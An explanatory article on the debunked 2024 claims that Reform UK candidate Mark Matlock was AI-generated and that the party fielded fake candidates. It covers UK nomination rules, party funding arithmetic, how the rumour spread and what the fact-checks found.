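# False claims that Reform UK candidates were AI-generated in the 2024 UK general election

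## The 2024 election, paper candidates and the rules for standing

In July 2024, social media posts claimed that Mark Matlock, Reform UK's candidate for Clapham and Brixton Hill in London, was AI-generated and that dozens of the party's other candidates did not exist. The claims were false. The fact-checking charity Full Fact and others confirmed that Matlock is a real person who used an edited photograph, and the BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked* found no evidence that any Reform candidate was fake.

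On 22 May 2024, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, called an early election for 4 July. Nominations closed on 7 June, which gave every party sixteen days to finish its list of candidates. Reform UK, a right-wing party led by Nigel Farage, had many gaps in its list and filled some of them with its own staff and their friends and relatives. It ended up contesting 609 of the 650 seats. According to UK Parliament's *Reform UK General elections*, the party won five seats with 4,117,610 votes, 14.3% of the total. It averaged about 6,760 votes per candidate. Each constituency elects only the candidate with the most votes, so a party with thinly spread support can collect millions of votes and hardly any MPs. Most Reform candidates had no realistic prospect of winning.

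### Candidates who do not campaign

A paper candidate is a real person who lets a party put their name on the ballot but does little or no campaigning. British elections have long had paper candidates. The Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and regulates political finance, told the BBC that no rule requires general election candidates to do a minimum amount of campaigning.

Parties of every size field paper candidates for much the same reasons. Supporters in a hopeless seat can vote for the party they prefer, and their votes add to its national total, as Mashishi and Kivi explained in *Reform’s ‘ghost candidates’ are paper candidates who actually exist* (2024), an analysis for the fact-checking site Logically Facts. For an opposition party, a higher total also brings more public money. Paper candidates occasionally win, as in 2022, when Labour unexpectedly took a council seat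 in Hampstead Town, a safe Conservative ward.

A paper candidate is hard to tell from an invented one. Neither posts much on social media or attends hustings, the public meetings where candidates answer voters' questions, and neither is likely to appear at the count, where candidates usually watch officials count the votes and announce the result. Most of what made people suspicious in July 2024 was this kind of absence.

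Missing contact details are weaker evidence that a candidate is fake than they may seem, though how weak varies by election. The UK has no official national directory of candidates and does not require them to give contact details, so voters rely on a crowdsourced database from Democracy Club. Using it, de Quay (2025), of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, found that only a quarter of candidates in the 2025 local elections gave a campaign email address. The Conservatives had the highest share, at 32%, compared with 16% for Reform.

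For the 2024 general election, by contrast, the same project found an email address for 95% of the 1,757 candidates it monitored. That figure may overstate how easy candidates were to contact overall, because the project monitored fewer than half of them and may have counted generic party inboxes. Even so, the blank pages on Reform's website were unusual for a general election, and people had reason to notice them.

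### What a candidate had to prove

Getting onto the ballot paper in 2024 went like this:

1. Ten registered electors of the constituency signed the nomination paper: a proposer, a seconder and eight others.
2. The candidate signed a declaration that they met the legal qualifications, which cover age, citizenship (British, Irish or Commonwealth) and the absence of any disqualification.
3. The candidate had an election agent, the person legally responsible for running the campaign and accounting for its money.
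4. Someone delivered the papers, before the deadline, to the returning officer, the official who accepts nominations and runs the election in a constituency. This could be the candidate, but the proposer, the seconder or the agent could do it instead.
5. The candidate or the party put down a deposit of £500, which came back if the candidate won more than 5% of the vote.

Nobody in this process had to show an identity document. The ten signatures were the main safeguard against an invented candidate, but they were not a strong one because electors could sign for someone they had never met.

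A returning officer who suspected that a candidate was not real could do very little about it. The legal commentator David Allen Green, in *What if a parliamentary candidate did not exist?*, traced this to the Electoral Commission's guidance, which tells officers to take nominations at face value and relies on a 1977 court case. Under that case, if nothing on the face of the nomination paper raises a doubt about who the nominee is, the officer is not entitled to investigate whether the name is authentic before accepting or rejecting the nomination. A reader commenting on Green's post recalled that the case arose because a returning officer in Dover had ruled out a council leader's nomination over a hyphen in his surname. If that account is right, it helps explain the rule, since an official with the power to investigate nominations also has the power to keep people off the ballot. Under the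 rule, candidates did not have to prove their identity to anyone, although voters had to prove theirs at the polling station, a discrepancy that Green and many others remarked on in July 2024.

The law relied on punishing false nominations afterwards. Under section 65A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, anyone who knowingly causes or permits a false name or home address for a candidate to appear in nomination papers commits a corrupt practice, the more serious of the two classes of election offence. This would presumably cover an agent or party official who invented a candidate.

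People have invented candidates before. Green cites an example from 2017 in which a court convicted the defendant of using a false instrument, a general fraud offence. The reader who recalled the Dover dispute also described someone nominating a shop mannequin in a Scottish local election. According to the reader, the resulting trial collapsed because prosecutors had charged the defendant under section 65A, which does not cover Scottish local elections. Still, Green thought that dishonestly inventing a candidate at a general election would be so extraordinary that there had to be a better explanation for the doubts about Reform, and he made no allegation against the party.

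A false nomination is a crime, so the police investigate it and the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute. The Electoral Commission has no jurisdiction over such cases, as its spokesperson told journalists who asked about Reform. David Howarth, a former electoral commissioner, called the record of the police "patchy, to say the least" in *Reform’s 'phantom candidates' expose major loophole in our election law*, a joint article by Democracy for Sale and the newspaper Byline Times. He wanted the Commission to take over such cases and to have the resources to investigate them.

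No public body could quickly counter the rumour by announcing that it had checked the candidates and found them real. Returning officers were not allowed to check anything beyond the nomination papers themselves, the Electoral Commission had no remit to do so, and the police would have needed a substantive complaint. That left journalists and the party itself to do the checking.

### The bill now before Parliament

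This may change under the Representation of the People Bill, which the government introduced in February 2026. The bill would require candidates to provide evidence of their identity when they submit their nominations, and to sign a statutory declaration that they understand it is a crime to knowingly give false information. It completed its passage through the Commons on 2 September 2026 and had its first reading in the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Peers are now examining it clause by clause in committee. They held four sittings in November, and three more are scheduled for 9, 14 and 16 December, according to the timetable UK Parliament updated on 1 December. The Scottish Parliament's research service, in SPICe Spotlight's *The Representation of the People Bill* (2026), expected the bill to become law before the next general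 election, due by 15 August 2029.

It is still undecided which documents candidates could use to prove their identity. When the bill was in committee in the Commons, an MP asked whether candidates would need photographic ID. In the debate of 26 March, the same MP called it "slightly ironic" that ministers were tightening checks on candidates while loosening them for voters (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In June, the minister Samantha Dixon replied to a written question on the same point that regulations would settle the details once the bill became law (Parallel Parliament, *Elections*, 2026).

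The UK Government's policy paper *Nominations* (2026) does not present the bill as a response to the Reform rumour, or mention Reform at all. It objects in general terms to disruptive and "sham" candidates, and its one example from 2024 is of several people who stood under the same name in different constituencies. An identity check would not have kept Reform's paper candidates off the ballot, because they were real people and would have passed it, but it would have given returning officers an answer to the rumour when it started.

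### Did paper candidates bring Reform money?

Byline Times and Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, also suggested a motive in a joint article. They wrote that the "phantom candidates" had potentially netted Reform hundreds of thousands of pounds in extra Short money, and had raised the amount the party could spend on its campaign. The two effects have to be calculated separately.

Short money is public funding for opposition parties in the House of Commons, based on seats and votes won. It pays for parliamentary work such as research and may not go on campaigning. On the BBC's figures, a party received £22,295.86 a year for every seat it won at the general election and £44.53 for every 200 votes. (Democracy for Sale used £42.82 per 200 votes, which according to the Institute for Government, a think tank, was the rate for 2023/24. The difference is small.) For Reform's result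 the formula gives:

(5 × £22,295.86) + (20,588 × £44.53) = £1,028,263

Reform's votes appeared to be worth about £917,000 of a total grant of £1.03 million, but the party was not entitled to that total. Under the Members Estimate Committee's *Consolidated list of provisions of the Resolutions of the House* (2026), the grant to a party that won no more than five seats may not exceed 150% of the yearly staffing budget of an MP from outside London. This cap still applies if the party later gains MPs through by-elections or defections. The rule was not new, as the Institute for Government describes the same one for 2023/24. IPSA, which sets MPs' budgets, gives the 2024-25 staffing budget as £250,820 in its *Provisional staffing and office budgets for 2025-2026* (2025). That made the cap £376,230, the figure the BBC reported.

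Reform's five seats were worth £111,479, so it needed another £264,751 from votes, or about 1.19 million votes, to reach the cap on its grant. It won 2.93 million more than that, roughly the total for 430 of its candidates at the party's average. By 9 July, Byline Times had counted at least 75 candidates who had no public profile and had stayed away from hustings. If each had won the average Reform vote, which is probably generous for people who did not campaign, together they would account for some 507,000 votes. Subtracting those votes would leave Reform with 3.6 million, three times what it needed, and the same grant. Even without the cap, those votes would have been worth about £113,000 a year, so "hundreds of thousands" is accurate only as a total over several years.

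This nearly settles how much the party gained, but not its motive, because nobody knew the result when nominations closed. On 1 July Byline Times (2024) reported a forecast of seven seats and 5.2 million votes for Reform, which by the same formula would have meant around £1.3 million a year. With a sixth MP the cap would not have applied, and the votes Reform actually won would have raised its grant to about £1.05 million. Every paper candidate would then have earned the party a little. A candidate with 2,000 votes would have brought in £445 a year, but would probably have lost the £500 deposit. A party official could have thought this worth doing. There is no evidence that anyone at Reform reasoned this way, and the party said it wanted people everywhere to be able to vote for it.

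On 30 July 2024 Richard Tice, one of Reform's five MPs, asked the government to apply the cap on Short Money only to parties with fewer than three MPs, which would have been worth about £650,000 a year to Reform. Lucy Powell, the Leader of the House, replied that the policy was a matter for the House, according to Parallel Parliament's *Short Money* (2024).

For a year, Reform does not seem to have drawn even the capped sum. It accepted no public funds between July and September 2024, according to the Electoral Commission's *Political parties accept over £9m in donations in third quarter of 2024* (2024), and the next three quarterly releases, ending with *Political parties accept £11m in donations in second quarter of 2025* (2025), also show none. The party took its first sizeable amount, about £227,000, between July and September 2025, according to Holyrood magazine's *Reform banks 10m war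 chest thanks to crypto investor*.

The accusation is right, however, that extra candidates raise a party's spending limit. Each seat a party contested in 2024 added about £54,000 to its national limit, whether or not the candidate campaigned. With 609 seats, Reform could spend roughly £32.9 million. Without the 75 candidates on the Byline Times list, the limit would have been about £28.8 million. The higher limit would have helped Reform only if it spent more than £28.8 million, which is very unlikely. All UK parties together accepted £56.1 million in donations and public funds between April and June 2024, the quarter that covered most of the campaign, so Reform would have needed the equivalent of more than half that total. Parties have other income, such as membership fees, but fees would not easily make up a shortfall of that size.

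Candidates also have a local spending limit, which the Institute for Government puts at £17,000 in an average borough seat and £20,500 in an average county seat. The limit covers only the candidate's own campaign in that seat, and a paper candidate runs almost no campaign.

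## How an altered photograph grew into a claim about fake candidates

The rumour combined three claims that each need different evidence: that an AI model had made Mark Matlock's campaign picture, that Matlock did not exist, and that Reform had invented candidates across the country. Thomas (2024), in *Did parties field fake candidates in the UK general election?* for the broadcaster Euronews, described the claims as developing in that order, with an odd picture making people doubt Matlock and then the party's other candidates. The dates do not quite fit that account, because an X user was already puzzling over a Reform candidate who had no picture a week before Byline Times questioned Matlock's.

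### Before polling day

In that post, dated 26 June, the user asked of Helen Burns, the candidate in Glasgow North, "no socials, no biography, not even a face?" The user found everything about the party odd, but did not claim that anyone had invented Burns. Smith (2024) reproduced the post in *Did Reform put up fake election candidates?*, an article for the magazine Dazed.

Matlock became part of the story on 3 July, the day before the vote, when Byline Times published *Reform UK’s Invisible Candidates*. The reporter had been looking through the candidates in nearby seats and noticed Matlock, whose profile photo was "almost perfectly airbrushed" and whose website had a single video, of Nigel Farage. Two rival candidates had seen no sign of him. One of them, Shao-Lan Yuen of the Green Party, added: "I’ve heard suspicions that the image on his leaflets are AI generated." This was hearsay about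 the image, not the man, but it shows that the suspicion was circulating before the article appeared. The reporter also mentioned a candidate for Bristol South who lived in Gibraltar and one in Leeds North East with almost no digital footprint, and asked whom Reform was hiding, which assumes that the candidates were real people.

At about the same time, the satirical magazine Private Eye reached Matlock and printed his answer, "I am a real person." The software developer Willison copied the passage onto his blog. In it, the magazine told voters that Matlock "really does exist" and referred to the constituency "in which he is standing", so its writer must have finished before the polls closed. In the same passage, Private Eye wrongly described the campaign image as AI-generated, when it was an edited photograph of him.

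### What people saw

The picture showed a man with very smooth skin and oddly neat hair, wearing a turquoise tie in front of a Reform logo. Private Eye compared him to the puppets and costumed characters of the children's television show *LazyTown*. In *The misinformation crisis is upon us*, a comment piece for the Independent, Burrows (2024) compared the picture to someone's attempt to recreate Elon Musk in the computer game *The Sims*. In *Political Candidate Accused of Being AI Insists He Is a Living Human*, Tangermann thought it looked like the work of a low-grade image generator, but also wondered whether a beauty filter had made the face look even more fake than a current generator would.

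That last remark points to a weakness in the visual evidence. By mid-2024 image generators could make faces that passed for photographs, so a party that wanted to invent a candidate did not need to use a cartoonish image. Ordinary retouching also smooths skin and leaves a cut-out edge around the hair. People had good reason to think that somebody had altered the picture, but its look was weak evidence that the candidate did not exist.

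Other facts then seemed to confirm the suspicion. Matlock had not appeared at hustings. On the evening of 4 July he posted on X that he had pneumonia and would miss the count. The London Economic collected some of the replies, in which one user told him he was "just a made up candidate" and another asked why someone planning to attend a count in London was at a hospital in Gloucestershire. Full Fact noted that his X account was created during the campaign. After the election his website stopped working, which Mashishi and Kivi found had added to the speculation.

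Most of these clues followed from the same few facts, so they were not separate pieces of evidence. Matlock lived about 100 miles from the constituency. A first-time candidate who lives that far away is likely to be a stranger to his rivals, and to be near home if he falls ill. Candidates also open social media accounts for a campaign and let their websites lapse afterwards.

The idea of an AI candidate was also less outlandish than it would have been a few years earlier, because "AI Steve", an avatar created by Steve Endacott, had just stood in Brighton Pavilion. It was openly an AI and won 179 votes.

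### From forum threads to viral posts

Between polling day and 8 July, the doubts circulated mainly on forums. Matlock replied on X to "all those people on Reddit wondering if I’m real", and asked how someone who did not exist could be nominated. This defence was weaker than he seems to have thought, because a returning officer could check very little.

On the morning of 7 July, noblegiraffe (2024), a user of the parenting forum Mumsnet, started a thread titled *Was your Reform candidate a fake?*, which drew 373 replies. The opening post was about Burns, the subject of comic videos by a Glaswegian, and about candidates in North Northumberland and York Central who had left equally little trace. It did not mention Matlock. One of the links in the thread led to a post by Josiah Mortimer, a Byline Times journalist.

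Within hours, Mumsnet users were researching Burns. They found the Glasgow nomination papers, which gave her address as North West Leicestershire, and saw that a Helen Burns had also signed the nomination of the Reform candidate there. This was decent evidence that she was a real party supporter standing far from home. Some users found it suspicious instead, and when they discovered more Reform candidates nominating one another, one suspected "sleight of hand". Another thought the candidates were probably real because the party would surely not be stupid enough to attempt fraud on that scale. That evening noblegiraffe passed on a theory from Reddit that a real person might have stood under a false name, which could not be disproved just by finding someone at the right address.

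The claims went viral on 8 July, when an X user posting as Dr Bella wrote, "We might be on the verge of a HUGE SCANDAL." The rest of the post combined the three claims in a few lines: it raised suspicions that Reform had fielded people who were not real, asked for evidence that Matlock existed, and ended, "He looks AI generated." The only evidence it gave that the party had fielded fake candidates was Matlock's appearance in one photograph.

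The sources measure the reach of the posts in different ways:

- Full Fact counted almost 6,000 shares of a post suggesting that the leaflet image "looks AI-generated", which from its wording was probably Dr Bella's.
- A TikTok video questioning whether Matlock was a real candidate had more than 200,000 views, also according to Full Fact. Its maker claimed that he had attended no hustings and that none of his rivals had met him.
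- Mashishi and Kivi found nearly a million views for an X post that told readers to "look at his hair" and demanded an investigation, because fielding fake candidates is a crime.

These figures don't measure how many people believed the claim. Some viewers were laughing at it. The maker of the TikTok video also seems to have acknowledged at the end that Matlock was real, but anyone who stopped watching early would have missed that.

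Confirmation that Matlock was real spread the same day. Private Eye reposted its story from the previous week's edition, joking that he was "only partly AI-generated". Matlock spoke to the Independent by phone, and Byline Times added a note to its 3 July article saying that it too had confirmed his identity. He also appeared on the television channel GB News. Mashishi and Kivi date that interview to 9 July, but AOL's *Reform UK candidate insists he’s real after claims he was AI-generated* reproduces a post from 8 July congratulating the channel on the interview. GB News had published its own write-up, *Reform UK candidate hits back at trolls* (Pearce, 2024), on its website by 10.19am on 9 July.

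Some people still had doubts after the Guardian reported that Matlock had shown it his original photograph. In the thread that noblegiraffe had started, one user asked whom the paper had spoken to and objected that an emailed picture would prove nothing. Matlock also posted a video of himself dancing in his kitchen to show that he existed. According to Smith, some viewers then asked how a man with pneumonia could dance.

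### From one man to dozens

Matlock's profile on the Reform website had a photograph, a biography and a link to his own site, but the pages of the candidates who now came under suspicion gave only a name, a constituency and a generic regional email address. Smith listed Burns, Morag McRae in Glasgow South West, Kiera Alice Hubbard in Garston and Halewood and Ryan Powell in Sutton and Cheam, "and many more". Burrows picked out Max Nelson in Islington South, whose page showed a featureless white face. People treated both artificial-looking pictures and missing ones as signs of fakery, and a large part of Reform's list had one or the other. Green, the legal commentator, thought that suspecting people because they have no online presence "probably tells us more about this internet age" than about them.

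People had also noticed when candidates did not appear in person. At the Croydon count in the early hours of 5 July, the returning officer asked, "Is Mr Holman here?" and got no answer. Scott Holman was the Reform candidate for Croydon East, and his Conservative rival said that no one had seen him throughout the campaign. However, *Election complaint over Reform’s ‘ghost’ candidate in Croydon* (Downes, 2024) pointed out that Holman was on the local electoral register.

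In Scotland the search for Burns became a running joke under the hashtag #WhereIsHelen. STV News' *Reform candidates 'fully-fledged humans' and 'not made of lorne sausage'* reported that the comedian Kim Blythe flew to London to look for her local Reform candidate but failed to find her. Others were serious, including an X user who wrote that "someone who isn’t real" had tricked Burns's 1,655 voters. The Telegraph found Burns in Leicestershire on 10 July.

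Byline Times tried to count such candidates, and its totals varied. On 9 July its figure was at least 75, though Smith, writing the same day, gave it as at least 80 who were unidentified or had "other potential issues with their declaration". *‘Invisible’ Reform Candidates Could Have Swung Election Results in These Seats*, published by Byline Times on 12 July, put the total at around 50. The definition had also changed, so the lower total does not mean that Byline Times had retracted 25 or 30 names. The later figure covered candidates about whom voters could find almost no information before the election, such as a photo, a biography or direct contact details, whether or not they had attended hustings. None of the totals counted people who did not exist, and Byline Times wrote on 12 July that there was "no evidence to suggest the individuals do not exist".

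That article extended the argument to the election results, noting that in at least six seats an "invisible" Reform candidate had won more votes than the winning margin. This is a weak test of whether those candidates changed the outcome. In South Dorset, Morgan Young took 8,168 votes and Labour beat the Conservatives by 1,048. Had she not stood, the Conservatives would have needed to gain 1,049 more of her voters than Labour did, a lead equal to about 13% of her vote, which is plausible. In North Northumberland, the lead needed was 66% of Katherine Hales's 7,688 votes, which is much less plausible. Byline Times conceded that nobody can know where those votes would have gone.

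### How the rumour gained weight

The Guardian put the story in the national press on 8 July, reporting that Reform was "under pressure" to prove that all its candidates were real. The same report confirmed that Matlock was. Critics of the paper saw bad faith in this, and the post that AOL reproduced accused it of running the story after learning the truth. But the Guardian was reporting a demand for proof about the other candidates, and Matlock's existence did not prove theirs, although his picture had made the demand interesting. The Liberal Democrats also called on Reform to provide details about its candidates. Mashishi and Kivi, who recorded the call on 12 July, attribute no allegation of fakery to them.

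The next day, Byline Times and Democracy for Sale jointly published *‘If It Looks Like the Law Was Broken, Police Investigations Must Follow’*. The article described a "flood of complaints" to the Electoral Commission but gave no number, and the Commission confirmed only that it was aware of the claims. Byline Times said some of the complaints were a response to its own coverage, and it was inviting readers to send in more. The two outlets also acknowledged that the Guardian had found one suspected candidate to be real. The remarks they printed from politicians and campaigners were therefore published after Matlock's identity was known, although the speakers may have made them earlier.

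Most of those remarks were conditional. Margaret Hodge, a former Labour minister, called the affair "a potential scandal" and criticised the lack of identity checks and the Commission's lack of powers. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy wanted the police to investigate if it looked as though someone had broken the law. Jolyon Maugham, director of the Good Law Project, which brings public interest court cases, went furthest, referring to "troubling and potentially unlawful practice by the Reform Party". He added that a seat might need a new election if a "ghost" candidate could have changed the result, but he did not assert that such a candidate existed.

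People retelling the story could easily leave out these conditions. "Phantom candidate" can mean a candidate nobody saw or one who did not exist, and the joint article used the phrase while reporting suspicions that some "may not even exist". Downes, summarising the article the same day for the local news site Inside Croydon, turned this into a "strong suspicion" and described an elaborate effort to collect public money. He also reported that officials from another party had formally complained about Bob Bromley, the candidate for Croydon South, and that one official had said "even the name sounds made up". In the same article, Downes noted that Bromley had been elected as a Conservative councillor in Runnymede in 2021.

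In The Independent's *Reform UK chairman blames 'lefties nonsense and lies' for AI candidate theories*, Reform's chairman, Richard Tice, blamed the story on "lefties who can’t believe we did so well". He had rejected the allegations on television on 8 July, but Downes complained that he offered no proof that the other candidates existed.

At least one MP questioned whether her Reform opponent was real. Labour's Ruth Cadbury, the member for Brentford and Isleworth, raised the doubt on social media about David Kerr, who had not appeared at hustings or the count, according to ChiswickW4's *Ruth Cadbury Questions Existence of Reform Candidate* (2024), published on 10 July. After someone pointed her to a LinkedIn page for a man of the same name who worked in the constituency, Cadbury accepted that Kerr might be real and added, "I wonder about all the other Reform candidates?"

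## What the fact-checks found and how Reform UK explained itself

Cadbury's doubts about the other candidates took longer to answer than the doubts about Matlock, which journalists had settled by the night of 8 July. Some of their evidence that Matlock existed was much stronger than the rest.

The weakest evidence that Matlock was real was his own word, given to Private Eye and, by phone, to the Independent, since a phone call proves only that someone answers to that name. Fox News reported that he also gave the Independent what he said was the original photograph, taken outside the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford. This was better evidence because readers could compare it with the campaign picture, though a hoaxer could have faked the original too.

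The GB News interview would have been much harder to fake. Matlock answered the presenter's questions on screen and, as Pearce reported, took up a remark about Conservative failures by Andrew Rosindell, then a Conservative MP. A clip prepared in advance could hardly have done that. Full Fact's article confirms that the interview took place on 8 July. It said he had appeared "yesterday", and CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, dates the article to 9 July.

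Full Fact wrote that the Metropolitan Police had "reportedly" told Sky News that they had "confirmed the candidate's identity". Police can consult official records, so their confirmation would carry more authority than a broadcaster's. If the report is accurate, it is the only evidence that directly addresses the Reddit theory that a real person was standing under a false name. But it is second-hand, and Full Fact did not say what the police had checked.

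A Guernsey businessman who said he disliked Reform also recalled having dinner with Matlock nine years earlier, according to Bailiwick Express (2024), a Channel Islands news site. Each of these items alone leaves some doubt, but they could all be wrong only if a newspaper, a television channel, the police and a critic of Reform had independently made the same mistake.

Pneumonia explains less of Matlock's absence than some reports suggested. STV News reported that illness had stopped him from campaigning as well as from attending the count, but he told the Independent that he fell ill three days before election night, which leaves most of the campaign unexplained. Burrows gave the better reason that Matlock had spent the previous month knocking on doors for Farage in Clacton, the Essex seat that Farage won. Matlock told the Guardian that he had also done a leaflet drop in his own constituency,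 Clapham and Brixton Hill, but he was close to a paper candidate there.

### What happened to the photograph

Accounts of the campaign picture differ, starting with the Private Eye passage that Willison (2024) copied.

| Outlet | Account of the picture | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye, copied by Willison | AI-generated, for lack of a real photo in a turquoise tie | The magazine's |
| The Guardian, quoted by Full Fact | Tie and suit altered | Matlock's |
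| The Independent, quoted by Fox News | Background replaced with the Reform logo, tie recoloured | Matlock's |
| BBC | Doctored, "including adding a tie" | The BBC's |
| STV News | Real picture altered with AI, because the tie was the wrong colour | STV's |

In all five accounts, somebody either gave Matlock a tie he had not been wearing or changed the colour of his tie. All but Private Eye's start from a real photograph of him. The accounts differ on how much of the picture was invented. Recolouring a tie is a small edit, but adding a tie or replacing a suit means making up part of the image. Matlock's two versions are compatible, since an editor could have changed the suit, tie and background together. The BBC may have used "adding" loosely.

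Several outlets wrote that Matlock had admitted using AI, but none of them quoted him saying so. The London Economic relied on Private Eye, which used "AI-generated" as its own description and attributed only the reason about the tie to Matlock. Smith credited the admission to the Guardian, but the quotes other outlets took from that interview are about altering a tie and suit. A caption on Burrows's article says Matlock admitted using AI to alter the photo. By 10 July, ChiswickW4 had gone further than any of the earlier reports, describing an AI-generated image that "bore little relation to his true likeness".

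He may still have said it, and it may be true. By 2024 ordinary photo editors included generative AI features, which people use for edits such as replacing a suit. Nobody has named the editor, and Matlock may not have known which software was used, because he said that "they" had changed the tie. Tangermann took this to mean that he had asked Reform to do the work.

None of these outlets reported examining the image file, which might have recorded the software used. Mashishi and Kivi printed the two pictures side by side, which can show whether one derives from the other but not what tool made the changes. None of Matlock's explanations accounts for the very smooth skin, since changing the tie and background would not alter the face. The BBC called the picture airbrushed, which fits its appearance. It was an edited image of a real man, and whether the editor used AI remains unknown.

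### Where the other candidates came from

To test the wider claim, the BBC looked at where Reform had found its candidates. At least six had ties to Swadlincote, a small town in South Derbyshire, and three more lived or had lived in Coalville, another small town ten miles away. One of the Swadlincote group, Alison Devine, was personal assistant to the party's chief executive. She came second in Blackley and Middleton South, in Greater Manchester.

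Reform said it had run out of time. "We were desperate," a spokesperson told the BBC, adding that staff had turned to "friends, relations, office workers" and that one candidate had persuaded a partner to stand.

This accounts for much of what Mumsnet users had found sinister in the nomination papers. If a party recruits from one workplace and its social circle, its candidates will live in the same few places, stand hundreds of miles from home and sign one another's nomination papers. Helen Burns, the Glasgow North candidate, lived in Coalville. STV News reported that Morag McRae, who stood elsewhere in Glasgow, had an address in South Derbyshire. Morgan Young, the candidate in South Dorset, told the Times that she worked in the party's Leicestershire office.

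The BBC also found a Reform election agent who had never met his candidate and did not know what the man did for a living. The agent was sure the candidate was real because they had spoken "very briefly". "He was very frugal," the agent said. "We spent hardly anything." A brief conversation is weak proof of identity, but the agent's account is a believable description of a paper candidacy, since a candidate who is not campaigning has little to discuss with an agent.

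### Tracing candidates one by one

Mashishi and Kivi instead took candidates whom social media users had flagged as possible fakes and looked for traces of them outside the Reform website, in local newspapers, old election records and Facebook groups. They also questioned the party and some of the candidates. They found no evidence that any of them was fake, and they verified nine, including Matlock.

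The quality of the proof varied. Amanda Napper in Hartlepool was easy to verify. Her page on the party website was blank, but she had written an article for the Hartlepool Mail on 21 June, photographs showed her campaigning, and a local journalist had taken pictures of her at the count. Neither she nor Nathan McCollum in Burnley, whose local paper had printed his picture and manifesto two days before the vote, was a paper candidate. Scarlett O'Connor in Bristol North West was one, and on 18 June she wrote on Instagram and in a residents' group that she had completed the paperwork but would not be campaigning.

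Burns took longer to find. "I am a real person," she told the Telegraph on 10 July. She said she had not campaigned but had wanted to stand in Scotland because it meant something to her. She won 1,655 votes, 4.8% of the total according to UK Parliament's results, just below the share needed to keep her deposit.

For two of the nine, the evidence came from Reform. The party's regional manager directed Mashishi and Kivi to a 30-second video that the manager had posted on X on 8 July. In it Katherine Hales, the North Northumberland candidate, introduced herself and confirmed that she had stood. Byline Times later added a note to its article saying that she had been identified on Facebook. In Greenwich and Woolwich, the only trace of Abdoul Aziz Ndiaye was a photograph that a neighbouring Reform candidate had posted on 3 June. The date makes the photograph stronger evidence, because it is four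 days before nominations closed and a month before anyone accused the party of inventing people. But the neighbouring candidate supplied the name, and Ndiaye did not answer a request for comment.

Full Fact and Euronews reached similar verdicts with less investigation of their own. Full Fact rated the claim about Matlock "False", citing the Guardian, GB News and the reported police statement. That rating covers only Matlock; for the other candidates, Full Fact printed Reform's denial. Thomas concluded in Euronews on 16 July that there was "no real evidence" of fake candidates, relying on other outlets for Matlock's identity and on the BBC for the recruitment story. The four verdicts therefore rest on two original inquiries into the wider claim, by the BBC and Logically Facts, and on a few reports about Matlock.

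The fact-checks did not stop people from making the accusation again. Full Fact's *No, Reform UK did not field a ‘fake’ candidate in Norfolk* examines an X post, with more than 380,000 views, which claimed that newly elected county councillor George Boyd did not exist. BBC Verify had spoken to him, and the local party's Facebook page had photographs from recent months of him with other campaigners.

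### Reform's replies

Reform's position hardly changed during the week. A party source told the Guardian that the candidates were "categorically real" and that, given the rush, "a few" were paper candidates. On 10 July a spokesperson told STV News that Reform had done its "level best" to find local people and had used others where it could not. "We didn't carve them out of lorne sausage," he said, referring to a square sausage popular in Scotland. He pointed out that other parties had fielded paper candidates for years.

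"A few" was probably an understatement. The BBC found nine candidates with links to just two towns. Byline Times listed around 50 candidates about whom voters could learn almost nothing, though some of them may have campaigned.

Gawain Towler, a Reform spokesperson, gave a separate explanation for the blank web pages, telling Mashishi and Kivi that the party's "single webmaster literally did not have the time to update all the profiles". Their findings partly support him, because Napper and McCollum had blank pages although they were campaigning and had pictures and biographies that the party could have used. A party trying to hide its paper candidates would have had no reason to leave out active ones. But an overworked webmaster does not explain why candidates missed hustings, or why some leaflets carried photographs of Farage and Tice instead of the candidate. Hales's case suggests that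 the delays went beyond the website. A Facebook post on 22 June presented her as newly selected, although she must have been on the ballot since nominations closed on 7 June.

Richard Tice, the party chairman, called the idea of an AI candidate an "absurd suggestion" and "pathetic" on *Good Morning Britain* on 10 July, the Wisbech Standard (2024) reported, and repeated his complaint about "lefties". "All you had to do was look at his Twitter feed," he said of Matlock. The feed was unlikely to reassure many people, because Matlock had opened the account during the campaign and some of the suspicion came from his posts there. It also had nothing to do with the other 608 candidates.

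### What the checks could not settle

Nobody published a check of all 609 candidates. The BBC did not say how many it had looked into, and Mashishi and Kivi did not say how many flagged candidates they had failed to trace. The finding of "no evidence of fakes" therefore applies only to the cases that journalists examined.

Finding that nine randomly chosen candidates were all real would have been strong evidence against dozens of fakes, but almost none against a handful. If Mashishi and Kivi had drawn nine names at random from the 75 that Byline Times had counted by 9 July, the chance that all nine would be real was about 2% if 24 of the 75 were invented, and 52% if only five were.

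The real check differed from this in two ways, one that strengthens the evidence against invented candidates and one that weakens it. Mashishi and Kivi began with people whom others already suspected, and an invented candidate would most likely have been among them. But nobody can verify a person who does not exist, so a list of verified candidates will contain only real people, whether or not the party invented others.

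The better argument against even a few fakes is that Reform had little to gain from them. An invented candidate needed the same ten signatures and £500 deposit as a real person willing to stand, and exposed whoever was responsible to prosecution. Alan Mendoza, director of the Henry Jackson Society think tank, told Fox News that the scheme would also collapse if such a candidate won. This could have happened, since by Reform's own account James McMurdock, one of its five MPs, had started out as a paper candidate.

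ChiswickW4 mentioned reports of a nominee who had not known about the nomination, but gave no name or source. If true, this would be serious, and a journalist who confirmed only that the person existed would not find out whether they had agreed to stand.

The complaint that Reform had told voters too little remained. Cadbury conceded that her opponent might be real, but said it was another thing for a candidate "to be completely anonymous and avoid all contact with voters". The party told the BBC that a paper candidacy is "just putting a name on a piece of paper", and that without one its supporters would have nobody to vote for. That is a fair reason to field paper candidates, but it doesn't justify leaving their pages blank, since O'Connor had explained herself to her constituents in a single post. Secrecy can also hide things that voters would want to know. Byline Times reported that little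 information was available about Hugo Miller, the candidate in Horsham, until Channel 4 found racist posts on his personal Facebook page. Reform dropped him, but he still received 6,116 votes.

Byline Times's argument that "invisible" candidates might have decided at least six seats was weaker. Its most plausible example was South Dorset, where the runner-up would have needed a 13% lead over the winner among Reform's voters to take the seat. The lead needed was 41% in Horsham and 66% in Sutton and Cheam. It was only 19% in Tatton, but Labour came second to the Conservatives there and would have had to gain far more than they did from the removal of a candidate to the right of both parties.

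The calculation also compares a paper candidate with no candidate at all, although Reform was entitled to stand in all these seats. If the objection is that voters could not see the candidate, it should compare the paper candidate with a Reform candidate who campaigned. That candidate would probably have taken more votes from the other parties.

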